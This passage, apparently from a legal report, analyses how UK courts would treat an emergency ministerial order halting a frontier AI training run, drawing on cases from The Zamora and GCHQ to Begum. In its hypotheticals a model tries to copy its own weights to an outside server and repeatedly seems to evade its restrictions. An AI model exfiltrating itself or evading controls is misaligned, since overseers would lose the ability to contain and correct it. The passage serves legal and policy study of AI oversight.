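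Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones run out, but each new set has to meet all the conditions again, which could become harder with time. After three months with the weights locked, the company would ask what emergency was about to occur. The minister would say that the danger would return once someone unlocked them. That may be true, but it is an argument for permanent legislation. A court might tolerate one or two renewals while ministers prepared a bill. If they had prepared nothing, renewing the order for a fifth month would look like using a temporary power to make a permanent rule.

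### Why courts can quash the regulations on human rights grounds

Under section 30(2), emergency regulations count as subordinate legislation for the purposes of the Human Rights Act, even if they amend an Act of Parliament or the King makes them by Order in Council. A court can therefore quash regulations that breach Convention rights, which it could not have done under the government's original proposal to treat them as primary legislation.

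Clause 25 of the draft bill, published in June 2003, would have treated emergency regulations as primary legislation under the Human Rights Act, so a judge who found a breach could have made only a declaration of incompatibility. This effect was narrower than the exclusion of judicial review that Statewatch thought possible. Lord Williams of Mostyn told the Lords that people could still challenge actions taken under the regulations, and that courts could still strike down the regulations themselves on grounds other than Convention rights (Hansard, 2003). He defended the clause by arguing that emergency regulations were a unique case.

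A joint parliamentary committee examined the draft and reported that November. Statewatch's *UK* (2003) quotes the committee's warning that the bill, "in the wrong hands", could be used to undermine laws underpinning the constitution and infringe human rights. The government then dropped clause 25. In the debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 29* (2004), the minister, Douglas Alexander, cited the committee's report as a reason for dropping it and said the clause had been included "to prompt discussion". The Liberal Democrat Richard Allan replied that it had also prompted "horrified responses", and credited the campaign groups Liberty and Justice with raising the point.

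Dropping the clause was not enough, because the Human Rights Act itself treats some regulations as primary legislation, particularly those that amend an Act, which emergency regulations will often need to do. So in February 2004 Alexander moved the amendment that became section 30(2), explaining that it would allow courts to strike the regulations down.

A government lawyer might argue that the Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers disapply the Human Rights Act to a halt order without changing the text of the Human Rights Act. Section 22 lets regulations "disapply or modify" an Act, whereas section 23 only forbids them to "amend" the Human Rights Act. Members of Parliament had foreseen a similar problem, and a Conservative amendment described in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 21* (2004) would have protected the Human Rights Act from being disapplied as well as modified. A court would almost certainly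 reject the argument, because the person making the regulations has to certify that they are compatible with Convention rights, and section 30(2) would be pointless if ministers could disapply the Act it refers to.

### Why ministers did not use Part 2 in the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, when the use of Part 2 seemed most likely, ministers instead imposed the English lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 and took further powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020. Part 2 remained unused in April 2026, when Mason (2026), in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, wrote that the reasons for not using it in the pandemic were still "disputed in Whitehall's folk-memory".

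In March 2020 Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that, according to legal experts, the government had known about Covid-19 for too long for it to count as an emergency under the Act. If that were right, an AI company would have a strong argument against a halt order under Part 2, because officials have warned publicly about loss of control for years. But neither section 19 nor section 21 requires an emergency to be unexpected, and the Court of Appeal later thought that the pandemic did fit the definition. The better reading is that a long warning makes it harder to show urgency and necessity, since it gives ministers time to use or obtain other powers.

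The legal scholar Clive Walker, whose work Mason cites, suggested a less flattering explanation in 2014. He wrote that politicians dislike admitting that a crisis may be beyond their control and do not want the scrutiny that comes with Part 2. His explanation predates the events of 2020 but fits them. Under the 1984 Act, ministers could wait 28 days for Parliament's approval, not counting long recesses. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended more parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers, with safeguards such as time limits and regular reports on their use. Part 2 already has strict time limits, which may be part of the reason ministers avoid it.

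Mason considers the Act inadequate for a major war, mainly because emergency regulations cannot introduce conscription, prohibit strikes or impose serious criminal penalties. A government trying to stop an AI training run would not need to conscript people or prohibit strikes, so only the limit on penalties would hinder it.

### What *Dolan* would mean for a developer

The businessman Simon Dolan challenged the first English lockdown in *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another*. In the Court of Appeal, Burnett, King and Singh (2020) rejected every part of his case. Several of their reasons would apply to an order halting frontier AI work.

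Dolan mainly argued that the 1984 Act allowed restrictions on infected individuals or particular groups but not on the whole population. The judges held that the words of the main power "could not be broader" and that Parliament had rewritten the Act in 2008 to deal with a modern epidemic. He also relied on the principle of legality, under which courts presume that general or ambiguous words do not override fundamental rights. This argument failed because the Act was quite specific about closing premises and restricting movement. A developer would have the same difficulty with section 22, which expressly mentions confiscation without compensation. It would have more room to argue about section 21, because it would deny that there was an emergency at all, whereas nobody in *Dolan* doubted that there was an epidemic.

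Dolan then argued that ministers should have used the Civil Contingencies Act, which has a different parliamentary timetable. The judges accepted that the Act probably would have covered the pandemic, although they had not heard detailed argument on it, and agreed with the government that it was "an Act of last resort". But they thought that if the 1984 Act gave ministers the power, it did not matter that another Act might have done so too. A minister who uses Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, by contrast, must consider what other Acts would allow, because section 21 makes this part of the test. A developer could therefore succeed with a version of the argument that failed for Dolan.

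The court found it "impossible to accept" that judges could intervene on grounds of irrationality, because the government had made difficult scientific judgements on expert advice and had to weigh health against the economy and education. The court gave the government's judgement more weight because Parliament had approved the regulations. Such approval would also help a minister defend a halt order, and under Part 2 it would come within days. Parliament's approval ought to count for less if members voted on a summary without seeing the assessment.

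The property rights claim also failed. Dolan had not shown that the lockdown, rather than foreign travel bans and frightened passengers, had harmed his aircraft business. The judges added that the regulations only controlled the use of property and did not take it away, which gave ministers a particularly wide margin of discretion, and that the government's financial support for businesses counted in its favour. An AI developer could prove its losses much more easily. It would also object that it was receiving no compensation for its idle chips, though ministers could weaken that objection by offering some. But a 30-day halt also controls the use of property, so the wide margin would probably apply unless officials destroyed the model weights or kept them permanently.

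The most practical lesson from Dolan is that claimants need to file quickly. Dolan filed his claim on 21 May 2020, almost two months after the regulations came into force, and the judges had "serious doubts" that this was prompt enough. By the time they heard the case, the regulations were no longer in force and the claim was academic, meaning that a ruling would make no practical difference to the parties. The judges granted permission only on whether ministers had the legal power to make the regulations, because ministers were still making new rules under the same Act. They also discouraged "rolling" claims, in which a claimant keeps amending a case to challenge each new version of the rules.

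A developer facing a 30-day order should therefore sue within days and ask for a hearing within the month. If the order expired first, the court would probably decline to decide a dispute about test results. It would be more likely to decide a dispute about the meaning of "about to occur", because courts are more willing to decide an academic point if it concerns the wording of a statute and is likely to come up again.

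### Why the Scottish churches won

In *Philip v Scottish Ministers* (2021), a minister and 26 other church leaders challenged regulations that had closed places of worship in much of Scotland that January. Lord Braid, sitting alone in the Court of Session, ruled for the church leaders on 24 March. According to Judiciary of Scotland's *Success of churches in Court of Session action* (2021), he accepted that the regulations had an important aim and were rational, but ruled against them because the Scottish government had not shown that less restrictive measures would be inadequate, and because a total ban had a disproportionate effect on freedom of religion.

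The government lost largely because its own documents undermined its case. Its advisers had said that churches were generally following the guidance well and that limiting attendance to 20 people should be enough. Ministers gave no good reason for rejecting a lower limit or for banning private prayer. They had relied partly on a figure of 800,000 regular churchgoers, which the data did not support. They also could not adequately explain why jurors could sit safely in cinemas while worshippers could not meet in churches. Law & Religion UK's *COVID-19* (2021) quotes Lord Braid as saying that he had reached his conclusion "without in any way questioning the science".

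This part of the pandemic case law should worry a minister most. Suppose the AI Security Institute had advised that locking the weights would deal with the danger, and the minister had also banned all related research without recording why. A judge would not need a view on how AI models behave to see that the wider ban was unexplained. The same would be true if the order stopped one laboratory but let another carry on with a similar model. Ministers could avoid both problems by recording which milder measures they considered and why each would fail.

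A developer would have a weaker case than the churches. They were defending freedom of worship, which carries more weight than a company's interest in using its chips for a month, and Lord Braid still called the decision finely balanced. He held only that these regulations went too far in the circumstances in which ministers made them, not that churches had to open immediately or that restrictions were unjustified. *Banning Public Worship during the Pandemic?* (Baldwin, 2021) reports that the court did not issue a remedy. The Scottish government had already announced that the rules would probably change on 26 March, two days after the judgment. A developer that won in similar circumstances might get its ruling just as the order was about to end.

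Grez Hidalgo (2021), in *Hercules comes to Scotland*, found Lord Braid's reading of the evidence well documented but thought courts should generally be more deferential when they review emergency measures. Greene (2021), in *Closing places of worship and COVID-19*, objected that Lord Braid had neglected the state's duty to protect other people's lives and had been wrong to suggest that ministers could have relied on guidance, which would have left people unsure what the law was. The point about guidance matters for AI because a company would readily argue that a voluntary pause would have been enough. A minister could answer that a voluntary pause would be hard to verify and impossible to enforce.

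Greene also explained why pandemic cases may be a poor guide to national security cases. Governments can publish the evidence behind a lockdown, so they have little excuse for asking judges to trust them without seeing it, and he argued that they should have to earn any deference. A minister defending the example order would keep part of the assessment secret. On Greene's view of the pandemic, that secrecy would justify closer scrutiny, but judges have usually been more trusting in national security cases.

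## Justiciability: what the GCHQ case left to ministers and what it did not

In *The Zamora* (1916), a wartime dispute over copper, Lord Parker said in the Privy Council that those responsible for national security "must be the sole judges of what the national security requires". Government lawyers often quote this sentence when they want a court to trust a minister on national security. A minister defending a halt order would rely on it too, and the company would answer that the government lost the case.

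### The copper and the detainee

In April 1915 a British cruiser stopped the Zamora, a Swedish steamship carrying about 400 tons of copper from New York to Stockholm. The government suspected that the copper was bound for the enemy. A Prize Court, which decides whether wartime captures of ships and cargo are lawful, had to rule on the seizure, but the War Department did not want to wait. It applied for the copper under a rule, made by Order in Council, that required the judge to release a cargo whenever the Crown "desired" to requisition it, and the judge released the copper.

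The Privy Council, which heard appeals from the Prize Court, held that ministers could not change the law of that court by Order in Council. To take the copper before trial, the Crown had to need it urgently for defence or another matter of national security. Lord Parker added that a judge should normally treat an official's sworn statement of that need as conclusive, and he gave the reason in his famous sentence. But the Director of Army Contracts had sworn only that the Crown wanted the copper, and nobody had sworn that the need was urgent, so the judge should not have released it.

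The case helps a company less than it first appears to. The government could have answered the point about urgency by adding a few words to the affidavit. The owners also did not get their copper back, because the War Department had taken it long before and nobody could identify it any more. They could only claim damages later, if they proved that they were entitled to keep the cargo.

The judges were much less demanding in the Second World War. In May 1940 the Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, had Robert Liversidge detained under regulation 18B, which covered anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" to be of hostile associations. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked what the grounds were. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords refused by four to one to make the government tell him, holding that the Home Secretary only had to think that he had reasonable cause.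 Viscount Maugham's reasons included the risk of disclosing confidential information in court, and a minister with a secret assessment of an AI model would make the same point.

Lord Atkin dissented, saying the other judges had shown themselves "more executive minded than the executive". He cited many statutes and regulations with similar wording and argued that the words had always meant a cause that a court could examine. He also pointed out that the original regulation of September 1939 had let the Home Secretary detain anyone if "satisfied" of the facts, and that the government had replaced this wording two months later.

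Later judges agreed with him. In the 1979 *Rossminster* case, about tax inspectors who had raided homes and offices, Lord Diplock said that the *Liversidge* majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong". But the people whose papers had been taken still lost, because although the inspectors needed reasonable grounds for taking them, they did not have to reveal those grounds while the investigation continued, and the court presumed that they had acted lawfully until someone proved otherwise. A company under a halt order could likewise be right about what the law requires but unable to show that the minister had not met it.

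The wording of each power therefore matters. The National Security and Investment Act requires a minister to suspect a risk "reasonably" before calling in an acquisition, so a court can ask what the reasons were. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act uses the word "satisfied", which Lord Atkin thought left a minister acting in good faith with unlimited discretion. The *Tameside* case has since narrowed that discretion, so the company would have more room to challenge the order than Lord Atkin's reading would allow.

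Not everyone believes that judges have left the wartime attitude behind. Green (2021) wrote *In this country amid the clash of arms* in the month of the Supreme Court's *Begum* ruling. In it, he linked the *Liversidge* majority to an "unfortunate phrase" of Lord Reed, the court's President.

### The union ban

Lawyers call the House of Lords' decision in *In re the Council of the Civil Service Unions and others* (1984) the GCHQ case. Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) intercepts foreign signals and protects official communications. At the time, it employed more than 4,000 people at its main site in Cheltenham. Since 1947 the government had allowed and even encouraged them to join national trade unions.

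Between February 1979 and April 1981, GCHQ staff took industrial action seven times, mostly in support of national disputes over civil servants' conditions. On 9 March 1981 about a quarter of them went on strike for a day. The government considered acting in 1982 but did not want to draw attention to what GCHQ did. That reason no longer applied after May 1983, when the government publicly acknowledged the agency's intelligence work after one of the staff, Geoffrey Prime, was convicted of espionage.

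On 22 December 1983 Margaret Thatcher, who was both Prime Minister and Minister for the Civil Service, gave an oral instruction that GCHQ staff could no longer belong to national unions, only to a staff association that the agency's director had approved. The Foreign Secretary announced the change on 25 January 1984, to the complete surprise of the unions. Thatcher had acted under an Order in Council that regulated the civil service and rested on the royal prerogative, not on any Act.

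The unions sought judicial review. In the High Court Mr Justice Glidewell declared the instruction invalid because the government had not consulted anyone. In a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *GCHQ Cheltenham*, Viscount Whitelaw told peers that the government had won on four of the unions' five grounds. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling that August. In November the House of Lords unanimously dismissed the unions' appeal.

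The judges in the GCHQ case decided three separate points, two of them in the unions' favour. Although the unions lost, the case was therefore not a simple defeat for judicial review in security matters.

### Which prerogative powers a court will review

Before 1984, the traditional view was that a court could decide whether a prerogative power existed and how far it extended, but not whether a minister had used it properly. Lord Scarman, Lord Diplock and Lord Roskill rejected that limit. They held that whether a court can review the use of a power depends on the power's subject matter, not on whether it comes from the prerogative or an Act. Civil servants' conditions of employment are a suitable subject for a court.

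Lord Fraser and Lord Brightman agreed that Thatcher's instruction was reviewable because she had acted under powers that the Order in Council gave her, but they left open whether a court could review a direct use of the prerogative. The House of Lords settled the question in *Bancoult (No 2)* (2008), when it reviewed an Order in Council that stopped the Chagos islanders from returning home, but upheld it by three to two.

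Lord Roskill also listed powers that he thought courts could not review, which he called the "excluded categories". His examples were making treaties, defending the realm, granting mercy and honours, dissolving Parliament and appointing ministers. None of these was at issue in the GCHQ case, so the list was never binding, and parts of it have since changed. In 1993 the Divisional Court reviewed the Home Secretary's refusal to pardon Derek Bentley, who had been hanged forty years earlier. Parliament removed any doubt about its own dissolution by passing a 2022 Act that expressly forbids courts to question it.

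The defence of the realm is the category that matters for a halt order. If ministers relied on the prerogative, they would argue that stopping a dangerous model was an act of defence that no court could review. I don't expect this argument to rule out review entirely. Lord Roskill had in mind decisions such as where to station the armed forces, which are very different from an order to a private company about its own computers. Lord Diplock also accepted, citing *Burmah Oil*, that a court can decide whether a prerogative power exists even when the subject is national security. The company could therefore still argue from *De Keyser* that ministers must use a statute if one covers the matter.

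If the company lost that argument, the excluded category would be a serious obstacle. Lord Diplock found it hard to imagine a court striking down a decision made under the prerogative alone as irrational, because such decisions usually involve balancing policies in a way that judges are not equipped to do.

### The right to be consulted

The unions had no legal right to consultation. The Order in Council did not mention it, and the civil service code warned staff that the Crown could change their conditions at any time. But the government had always consulted staff before making important changes at GCHQ, and the judges held that this practice had created a legitimate expectation, which a court will protect even if the person has no other legal right to the benefit. The unions would have won if the case had not involved national security.

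An AI developer would find it harder to show a settled practice, because no minister has issued a halt order. It might try to rely on its years of discussing test results with the AI Security Institute, but those discussions were not about orders to stop work.

The developer has a better argument, however. Lord Diplock distinguished a decision that removes an expected benefit from one that alters a person's legal rights. The GCHQ staff lost only an expected benefit, because in law the Crown could dismiss them at any time. A company owns its chips and code, so the example order would alter its legal rights by stopping it from using them. A court would therefore start by presuming that the minister should hear the company before making the order, as the Supreme Court did for an Iranian bank in *Bank Mellat* (2013).

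### What the government had to prove

All five judges agreed with the government on the third point. Thatcher had feared that consulting the unions would provoke the disruption she wanted to prevent, and this concern outweighed the duty to consult.

The GCHQ decision was narrower than people often assume. The judges held that national security excused the government's failure to consult the unions before banning union membership at GCHQ. They did not hold that invoking national security defeats every other legal argument. By then the unions were challenging only the way the government had made the ban, and Lord Fraser said that its merits were not for the courts.

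Lord Fraser said that the government alone could decide whether security outweighed fairness, but that it had to produce evidence that security was in fact the reason for its decision. He took both rules from *The Zamora*. Lord Roskill similarly said that a court would not act on "a mere assertion".

Sir Robert Armstrong, the Cabinet Secretary, gave the evidence in an affidavit. He described the strikes and said that the one in March 1981 had virtually shut down parts of GCHQ. He attached union circulars that boasted about the damage. One said that walk-outs had "severely hit secret monitoring stations" and that the government would come under pressure from its NATO allies. A former director of GCHQ had also told a Commons committee that a union leader, when warned about disruption, replied, "You are telling me where I am hurting Mrs. Thatcher the most."

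That was strong evidence that strikes at GCHQ were dangerous, but the evidence about why nobody had consulted the unions was weaker. Armstrong said that consultation would have revealed GCHQ's vulnerabilities to "those who had shown themselves ready to organise disruption". He did not say explicitly that ministers had expected consultation to cause a strike. The government's lawyers had not made that argument to Mr Justice Glidewell, and the unions' barrister, Louis Blom-Cooper, called it an afterthought. Blom-Cooper accepted that a reasonable minister could have expected consultation to cause a strike but denied that Thatcher had. Lord Fraser and Lord Roskill read the affidavit as a whole and concluded that she had. Lord Scarman agreed, though he admitted that the evidence was open to criticism.

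Fellows, in *Council of Civil Service Unions v Minister for the Civil Service*, criticises the decision for allowing the executive to ignore natural justice "on the pretext of national security". The criticism is a little unfair to the judges, because the evidence requirement exists to catch pretexts. But they found a reason in an affidavit that did not quite state it, and a court that generous would probably miss a pretext that officials had prepared carefully.

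The unions complained to the European Commission of Human Rights in Strasbourg in May 1985 and lost there too (*Application No. 11603/85*, 1987). A new government lifted the ban in 1997.

### When security is plainly the reason

Suppose the AI Security Institute tests the model in the example and finds that it has tried to copy its weights to an outside server. The Institute tells the minister that evening, and the minister orders the halt the next morning. A senior official later sets this out in a sworn statement.

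A court would almost certainly accept that national security was the reason for the order and would be very reluctant to question the minister's view of the danger. The company could still argue that the minister had no power to make the order, had not met the conditions in the Act, or had breached its Convention rights. None of these arguments requires the court to decide for itself what national security needs, although the Convention rights argument comes close.

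The company would also ask why nobody had contacted it before the order was made. Under the GCHQ case, the minister needs evidence to justify the lack of warning as well as evidence of the danger. It might be enough to show that someone at the laboratory could have sent a copy of the weights abroad within an hour of hearing about the order. If officials had spent three weeks drafting the order while training continued, the minister could not easily plead urgency and would have to show that giving a warning was itself dangerous.

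### When the minister gives no evidence

Suppose the order merely states that it is "necessary in the interests of national security", and the minister's barrister repeats this in court without a witness statement. Under *The Zamora* and the GCHQ case, the government should lose any point that depends on security being the reason.

The company's victory might not last. The Privy Council said in 1916 that the normal course would have been to set the order aside and let the government apply again with proper evidence. A minister with a good reason could make a fresh halt order the next day, supported by an affidavit, and the company would have gained perhaps a few hours of training. The evidence requirement helps a company most when the minister has no honest evidence to give.

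Officials might also give their reason late, as the government did in 1984. Judges have become warier of this. In *Ermakov* (1996) the Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster council defend its decision on a homeless family with reasons that differed from those in its original letter. The council had a statutory duty to give reasons, so the rule might be less strict for a halt order. But if a minister first told the company that its model was unsafe for consumers, and then told the court that it threatened national security, the minister could expect the court to question the change.

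### When the motives are mixed

The hardest case for a court is one where the security concern is genuine but not the only reason for the order. For example, an email might show that another department wanted the halt to give a rival British laboratory time to catch up.

Public bodies often act for more than one purpose, which does not automatically make their decisions unlawful. Mr Justice Glidewell considered such a decision in another case in the same year as the GCHQ litigation. The Inner London Education Authority had power to spend money on informing the public, but it paid for an advertising campaign that was also meant to persuade people to oppose government spending limits. He held the decision unlawful because the improper purpose had materially influenced it.

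A court could apply the same test to a halt order. If the minister had read the email and ignored it, the order would probably survive. If the minister had extended the ban from two weeks to 30 days so that the rival could finish its own model, the company should win at least on the extra time. *The Zamora* would not help the government, because whether a minister wanted to help a competitor is a question of fact that a court can answer without expertise in national security. The company would have trouble finding the email, because although the government has a duty to be candid with the court about its reasons, claimants in judicial review cannot normally search its files.

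Pressure from an ally is different because it can itself create a security reason. In 2006 the Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems after Saudi Arabia threatened to stop sharing intelligence about terrorism. In the *Corner House* case (2008) the House of Lords held that dropping the investigation was lawful. The director of the Serious Fraud Office had resisted the pressure for some time, taken advice from the British ambassador and others, and concluded that lives were at risk. One of the judges, Baroness Hale, made clear that she disliked the result.

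If the United States threatened to withhold intelligence unless Britain stopped the training run, a minister could rely on *Corner House*, even if British officials thought the model was fairly safe. But the order would then rest on the loss of intelligence, and the minister would have to tell the court so, in secret if necessary. A minister using emergency regulations would also have to connect that loss with one of the harms listed in the Civil Contingencies Act. If the American threat concerned tariffs on British cars, the minister's reason for the order would be economic, and the evidence requirement is meant to expose ministers who present such a reason as national security.

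### Whether "non-justiciable" is still the right word

Lord Diplock called the question of what national security requires "par excellence a non-justiciable question". Lord Scarman agreed with the result but saw the court's task differently. He thought a court should first establish from evidence that national security was involved, then accept the government's opinion of what was needed unless no reasonable minister could have held it.

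The difference could decide a case in which the evidence shows that the minister had misread the test results and ordered a halt to the wrong model. A strict reading of Lord Diplock's phrase would prevent the court from questioning the minister's view that security required the halt. Lord Scarman's approach would allow the court to question it, because no reasonable minister would hold that view.

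Later judges have mostly moved towards Lord Scarman's view. In *Shergill v Khaira* (2014), a dispute about who controlled some Sikh temples, the Supreme Court said that issues beyond the courts' constitutional competence were rare and should be, because refusing to decide an issue can deny someone justice. In *Rehman* (2001) and *Begum*, the judges discussed how much weight to give the minister's assessment, which would have been pointless if they could not consider it. Giving weight to that assessment is deference, and "non-justiciable" is now a misleading description of most national security cases.

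In its 2019 judgment on the suspension of Parliament, the Supreme Court accepted that some uses of the prerogative may still be non-justiciable, or unsuitable for review, because of their subject matter, and referred to the GCHQ case. It avoided deciding whether suspending Parliament was one of them by treating the dispute as a question about the limits of the power, which courts have always been able to decide.

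For frontier AI, the clearest example of a non-justiciable decision would be one about a treaty. If the Prime Minister obtained the international agreement he proposed to seek through the G20, a developer could not ask a judge whether Britain should have signed it. But the developer could challenge a minister who ordered it to stop work because of the agreement, since a treaty gives ministers no new power over people or companies in the UK until Parliament legislates.

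## Deference as weight: from Rehman to Begum

Once judges stopped treating national security as wholly the government's business, they had to decide how far to trust a minister's view of a threat. Since 2001, mostly in cases about suspected terrorists, they have given that view a great deal of weight. But they still decide for themselves whether the minister has breached someone's Convention rights, so a company challenging a halt order would want to base as much of its case as possible on those rights.

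### *Rehman* and the prediction of danger

In December 1998 the Home Secretary decided to deport Shafiq ur Rehman, a Pakistani cleric working in Oldham, because MI5 believed he was recruiting and raising money for an Islamist militant group fighting in Kashmir. Rehman appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal that can hear secret intelligence. Parliament had created it in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights held that people facing deportation on national security grounds needed a better way to challenge the decision. SIAC allowed his appeal, partly because it thought the government had not proved its allegations. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and so did the House of Lords in *Rehman* (2001).

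Lord Hoffmann said that the meaning of "national security" was a question of law, but that it was for the government to judge whether deporting Rehman would serve it. SIAC had gone wrong by testing each allegation separately, as a criminal court tests the charges in an indictment. The Home Secretary was estimating how dangerous Rehman might be in future, and several doubtful reports can together justify concern.

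Under Lord Hoffmann's approach, SIAC could allow an appeal only if the minister's opinion had no factual basis, if no reasonable minister could have held it, or if the case raised an issue that was not for ministers alone, such as whether a deported person would face torture. Lord Slynn thought the government should also have to prove that any specific past acts it relied on had probably happened. Twenty years later, in *R v Special Immigration Appeals Commission* (2021), usually called *Begum*, the Supreme Court preferred Lord Hoffmann's approach.

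Lord Hoffmann added a postscript after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He wrote that decisions with such serious possible results for the public needed democratic legitimacy, so they had to be made by people "whom the people have elected and whom they can remove".

Suppose the AI Security Institute's assessment lists five incidents in which the model seemed to be trying to evade its restrictions, and the company's engineers can show that three were probably software bugs. On Lord Hoffmann's approach, the minister could still rely on the other two, and even on the chance that the engineers are wrong about the three. The company would have a stronger case if it could show that all five had the same innocent cause, because the assessment might then have no factual basis.

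### The Belmarsh detainees

After the September 11 attacks, Parliament passed the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Section 23 let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of international terrorism but could not deport them, often because they would face torture at home. The Convention right to liberty does not permit such detention, so the government made an order derogating from that right, which a state may do when an emergency threatens the life of the nation. The government held many of the men in Belmarsh prison in London.

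Nine judges, instead of the usual five, heard *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), and eight accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham gave "great weight" to the view of ministers and Parliament, because they had to predict what people around the world might do, and he thought it would have been irresponsible not to err on the side of safety. Lord Hoffmann, who had given the leading speech in *Rehman*, disagreed because he thought that terrorists could kill many people without threatening the life of the nation.

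The judges examined the detention much more closely, and seven of those eight held that it was disproportionate and discriminatory. The government had not locked up British citizens who were also suspected terrorists. It also let the foreign detainees leave for any country that would take them. One had gone to Morocco and another to France, where they could have carried on with any plot. A third was on bail and had to wear an electronic tag, stay at home and telephone a security company five times a day. Lord Bingham found it hard to see why such conditions would not be effective. The Attorney General had also suggested that it was undemocratic for judges to decide these questions. Lord Bingham rejected this because Parliament had told them to do so in the Human Rights Act.

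The House of Lords quashed the derogation order, which was subordinate legislation, and declared section 23 incompatible with the right to liberty and the ban on discrimination. Section 23 stayed in force because it was part of an Act, and most of the men remained in custody until Parliament replaced it with control orders in March 2005.

A developer could use the same argument without disputing the danger. If the halt order let it continue training the same model in Norway, the developer could ask how the order protected anyone, as the detainees did about the flight to France. But the judges in the Belmarsh case were protecting people from indefinite imprisonment, and a court would be less demanding about a month-long pause in training.

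### Lord Carlile's guest

In *R (Lord Carlile of Berriew) v Home Secretary* (2014), a group of MPs and peers wanted Maryam Rajavi, an Iranian dissident living in Paris, to speak about Iran at Westminster. The Home Secretary, Theresa May, refused to lift a 1997 ban on Rajavi's entry after the Foreign Office advised that Iran might retaliate against British people and interests if she came. The politicians argued that the ban breached their right to freedom of expression, and the Supreme Court rejected their case by four to one.

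The majority agreed that a court must decide for itself whether such a ban is proportionate. But the judges knew far less than the Foreign Office about how the Iranian government would react, and they saw no basis for rejecting the Foreign Office's forecast.

Lord Kerr, dissenting, was also prepared to accept the forecast. But he thought ministers had no special expertise in judging the value of free speech, so the court should decide that for itself. In his view, the right of parliamentarians to hear Rajavi at Westminster outweighed the risk of reprisals from a government hostile to democratic values.

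His approach would suit a developer, because the developer could accept the minister's forecast and still ask the judge to decide afresh whether the danger justified the order. Under the majority's approach, the judge also decides that question but gives some weight to the minister's view on it.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Begum*

Shamima Begum left London for Syria in February 2015, aged 15. She married a fighter for the Islamic State group (ISIL) and had three children, all of whom died. On 19 February 2019, when she was 19 and living in a camp in northern Syria, the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, took away her British citizenship. MI5 had advised him that anyone who had gone to Syria and aligned with ISIL was a threat to national security. His officials noted that people radicalised as children might be considered victims, but said this did not change the threat. They also said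 she was a citizen of Bangladesh and so would not become stateless.

Begum appealed to SIAC and asked to return to Britain for the appeal. Javid refused in June 2019 because she had not supplied the fingerprints and photograph that Home Office policy required. She challenged the refusal through a human rights appeal to SIAC and a judicial review in the High Court. In February 2020 SIAC accepted that she could not play any meaningful part in her citizenship appeal from the camp, but held that this did not mean the appeal should succeed.

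On 16 July 2020 the Court of Appeal, in *Begum v SSHD* (2020), ordered the Home Secretary to let Shamima Begum into the UK. Lord Justice Flaux held that she could not have a fair appeal otherwise, and that fairness outweighed the security concerns. He thought she seemed less dangerous than a man known as U2, whose case SIAC had decided in 2019. The police could arrest her when she landed, or ministers could impose restrictions on her under terrorism legislation.

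The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision on 26 February 2021. Lord Reed gave the judgment and found several errors.

One error was almost technical. A human rights appeal to SIAC can succeed only if the decision breached the Human Rights Act, but Begum's lawyers had relied on common law fairness, and had pointed this out to the Court of Appeal when they saw its draft judgment.

The Court of Appeal's error most relevant to a halt order was making its own assessment of the security risk with almost no evidence. No tribunal had yet heard the national security case against Begum. Neither the police nor prosecutors had given evidence about whether they could arrest and charge her, and nobody had explained whether restrictions would work or whether the authorities had the resources to enforce them. U2 was too dangerous to manage in Britain, but that did not prove that a less dangerous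 person could be managed safely. In the summary published with its judgment, the UK Supreme Court (2021) said that the Home Secretary's assessment did not get "the respect which it should have received".

Lord Reed also held that the right to a fair appeal did not override all other considerations. If Begum could not take part properly, SIAC could pause the appeal until she could, but it did not have to let her into the country or restore her citizenship. A company that could not answer secret evidence against its model would therefore need to argue more than that the hearing was unfair.

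The last error concerned a Home Office policy against removing people's citizenship while they were abroad if doing so would expose them to a real risk of death or torture. The policy used the same test as the Convention, so the Court of Appeal thought SIAC should decide for itself whether Begum faced that risk. Lord Reed disagreed because a policy guides a minister's discretion but does not give anyone a Convention right. SIAC could therefore ask only whether Javid had applied the policy reasonably. If Begum had been able to rely on the Convention itself, SIAC would have had to assess the risk for itself.

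The judgment makes the same distinction throughout. A tribunal reviewing a minister's discretionary security decision applies largely the same grounds as an ordinary judicial review, including whether the minister had evidence for the facts. It must respect the minister's view on matters that nobody can verify objectively, including how serious the risk is, whether other measures would control it and how much danger is acceptable. But when the tribunal reviews compliance with the Human Rights Act, "it has to make its own independent assessment".

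### Begum's case since 2021

The Supreme Court's 2021 ruling did not decide whether depriving Begum of citizenship was lawful, though politicians sometimes describe it as if it had. In The Independent's *Mahmood ready to ‘robustly defend’ Begum citizenship decision to European judges*, the shadow home secretary, Chris Philp, says that "our own Supreme Court found that depriving her of citizenship was lawful". A few weeks after the ruling, Critical Legal Thinking's *The Begum Judgment on the Couch* (2021) complained that no court had yet examined the decision to remove her citizenship, although that decision had started the dispute.

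Begum could have waited in the hope of taking part later, but she proceeded without giving evidence. SIAC heard the appeal in November 2022 and dismissed it on 22 February 2023. According to the Court of Appeal's *Begum v SSHD* (2024), SIAC described the case as one "of great concern and difficulty". SIAC found a credible suspicion that traffickers had taken her to Syria for sexual exploitation, but held that the Home Secretary could still lawfully treat her as a threat.

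The Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed her next appeal on 23 February 2024. The judges said that some might call the decision harsh and others might say she had brought it on herself, but that their only task was to decide whether it was unlawful. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal that August.

Begum applied to the European Court of Human Rights in December 2024. A year later the court asked the British government four questions. One was whether Article 4 of the Convention, which prohibits slavery and forced labour, had obliged Javid, as Home Secretary, to consider whether she was a trafficking victim before he took away her citizenship. She could win on that point even if MI5 had assessed the threat correctly, because the breach would be Javid's failure to consider whether she had been trafficked.

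### Possibilities, probabilities and *U3*

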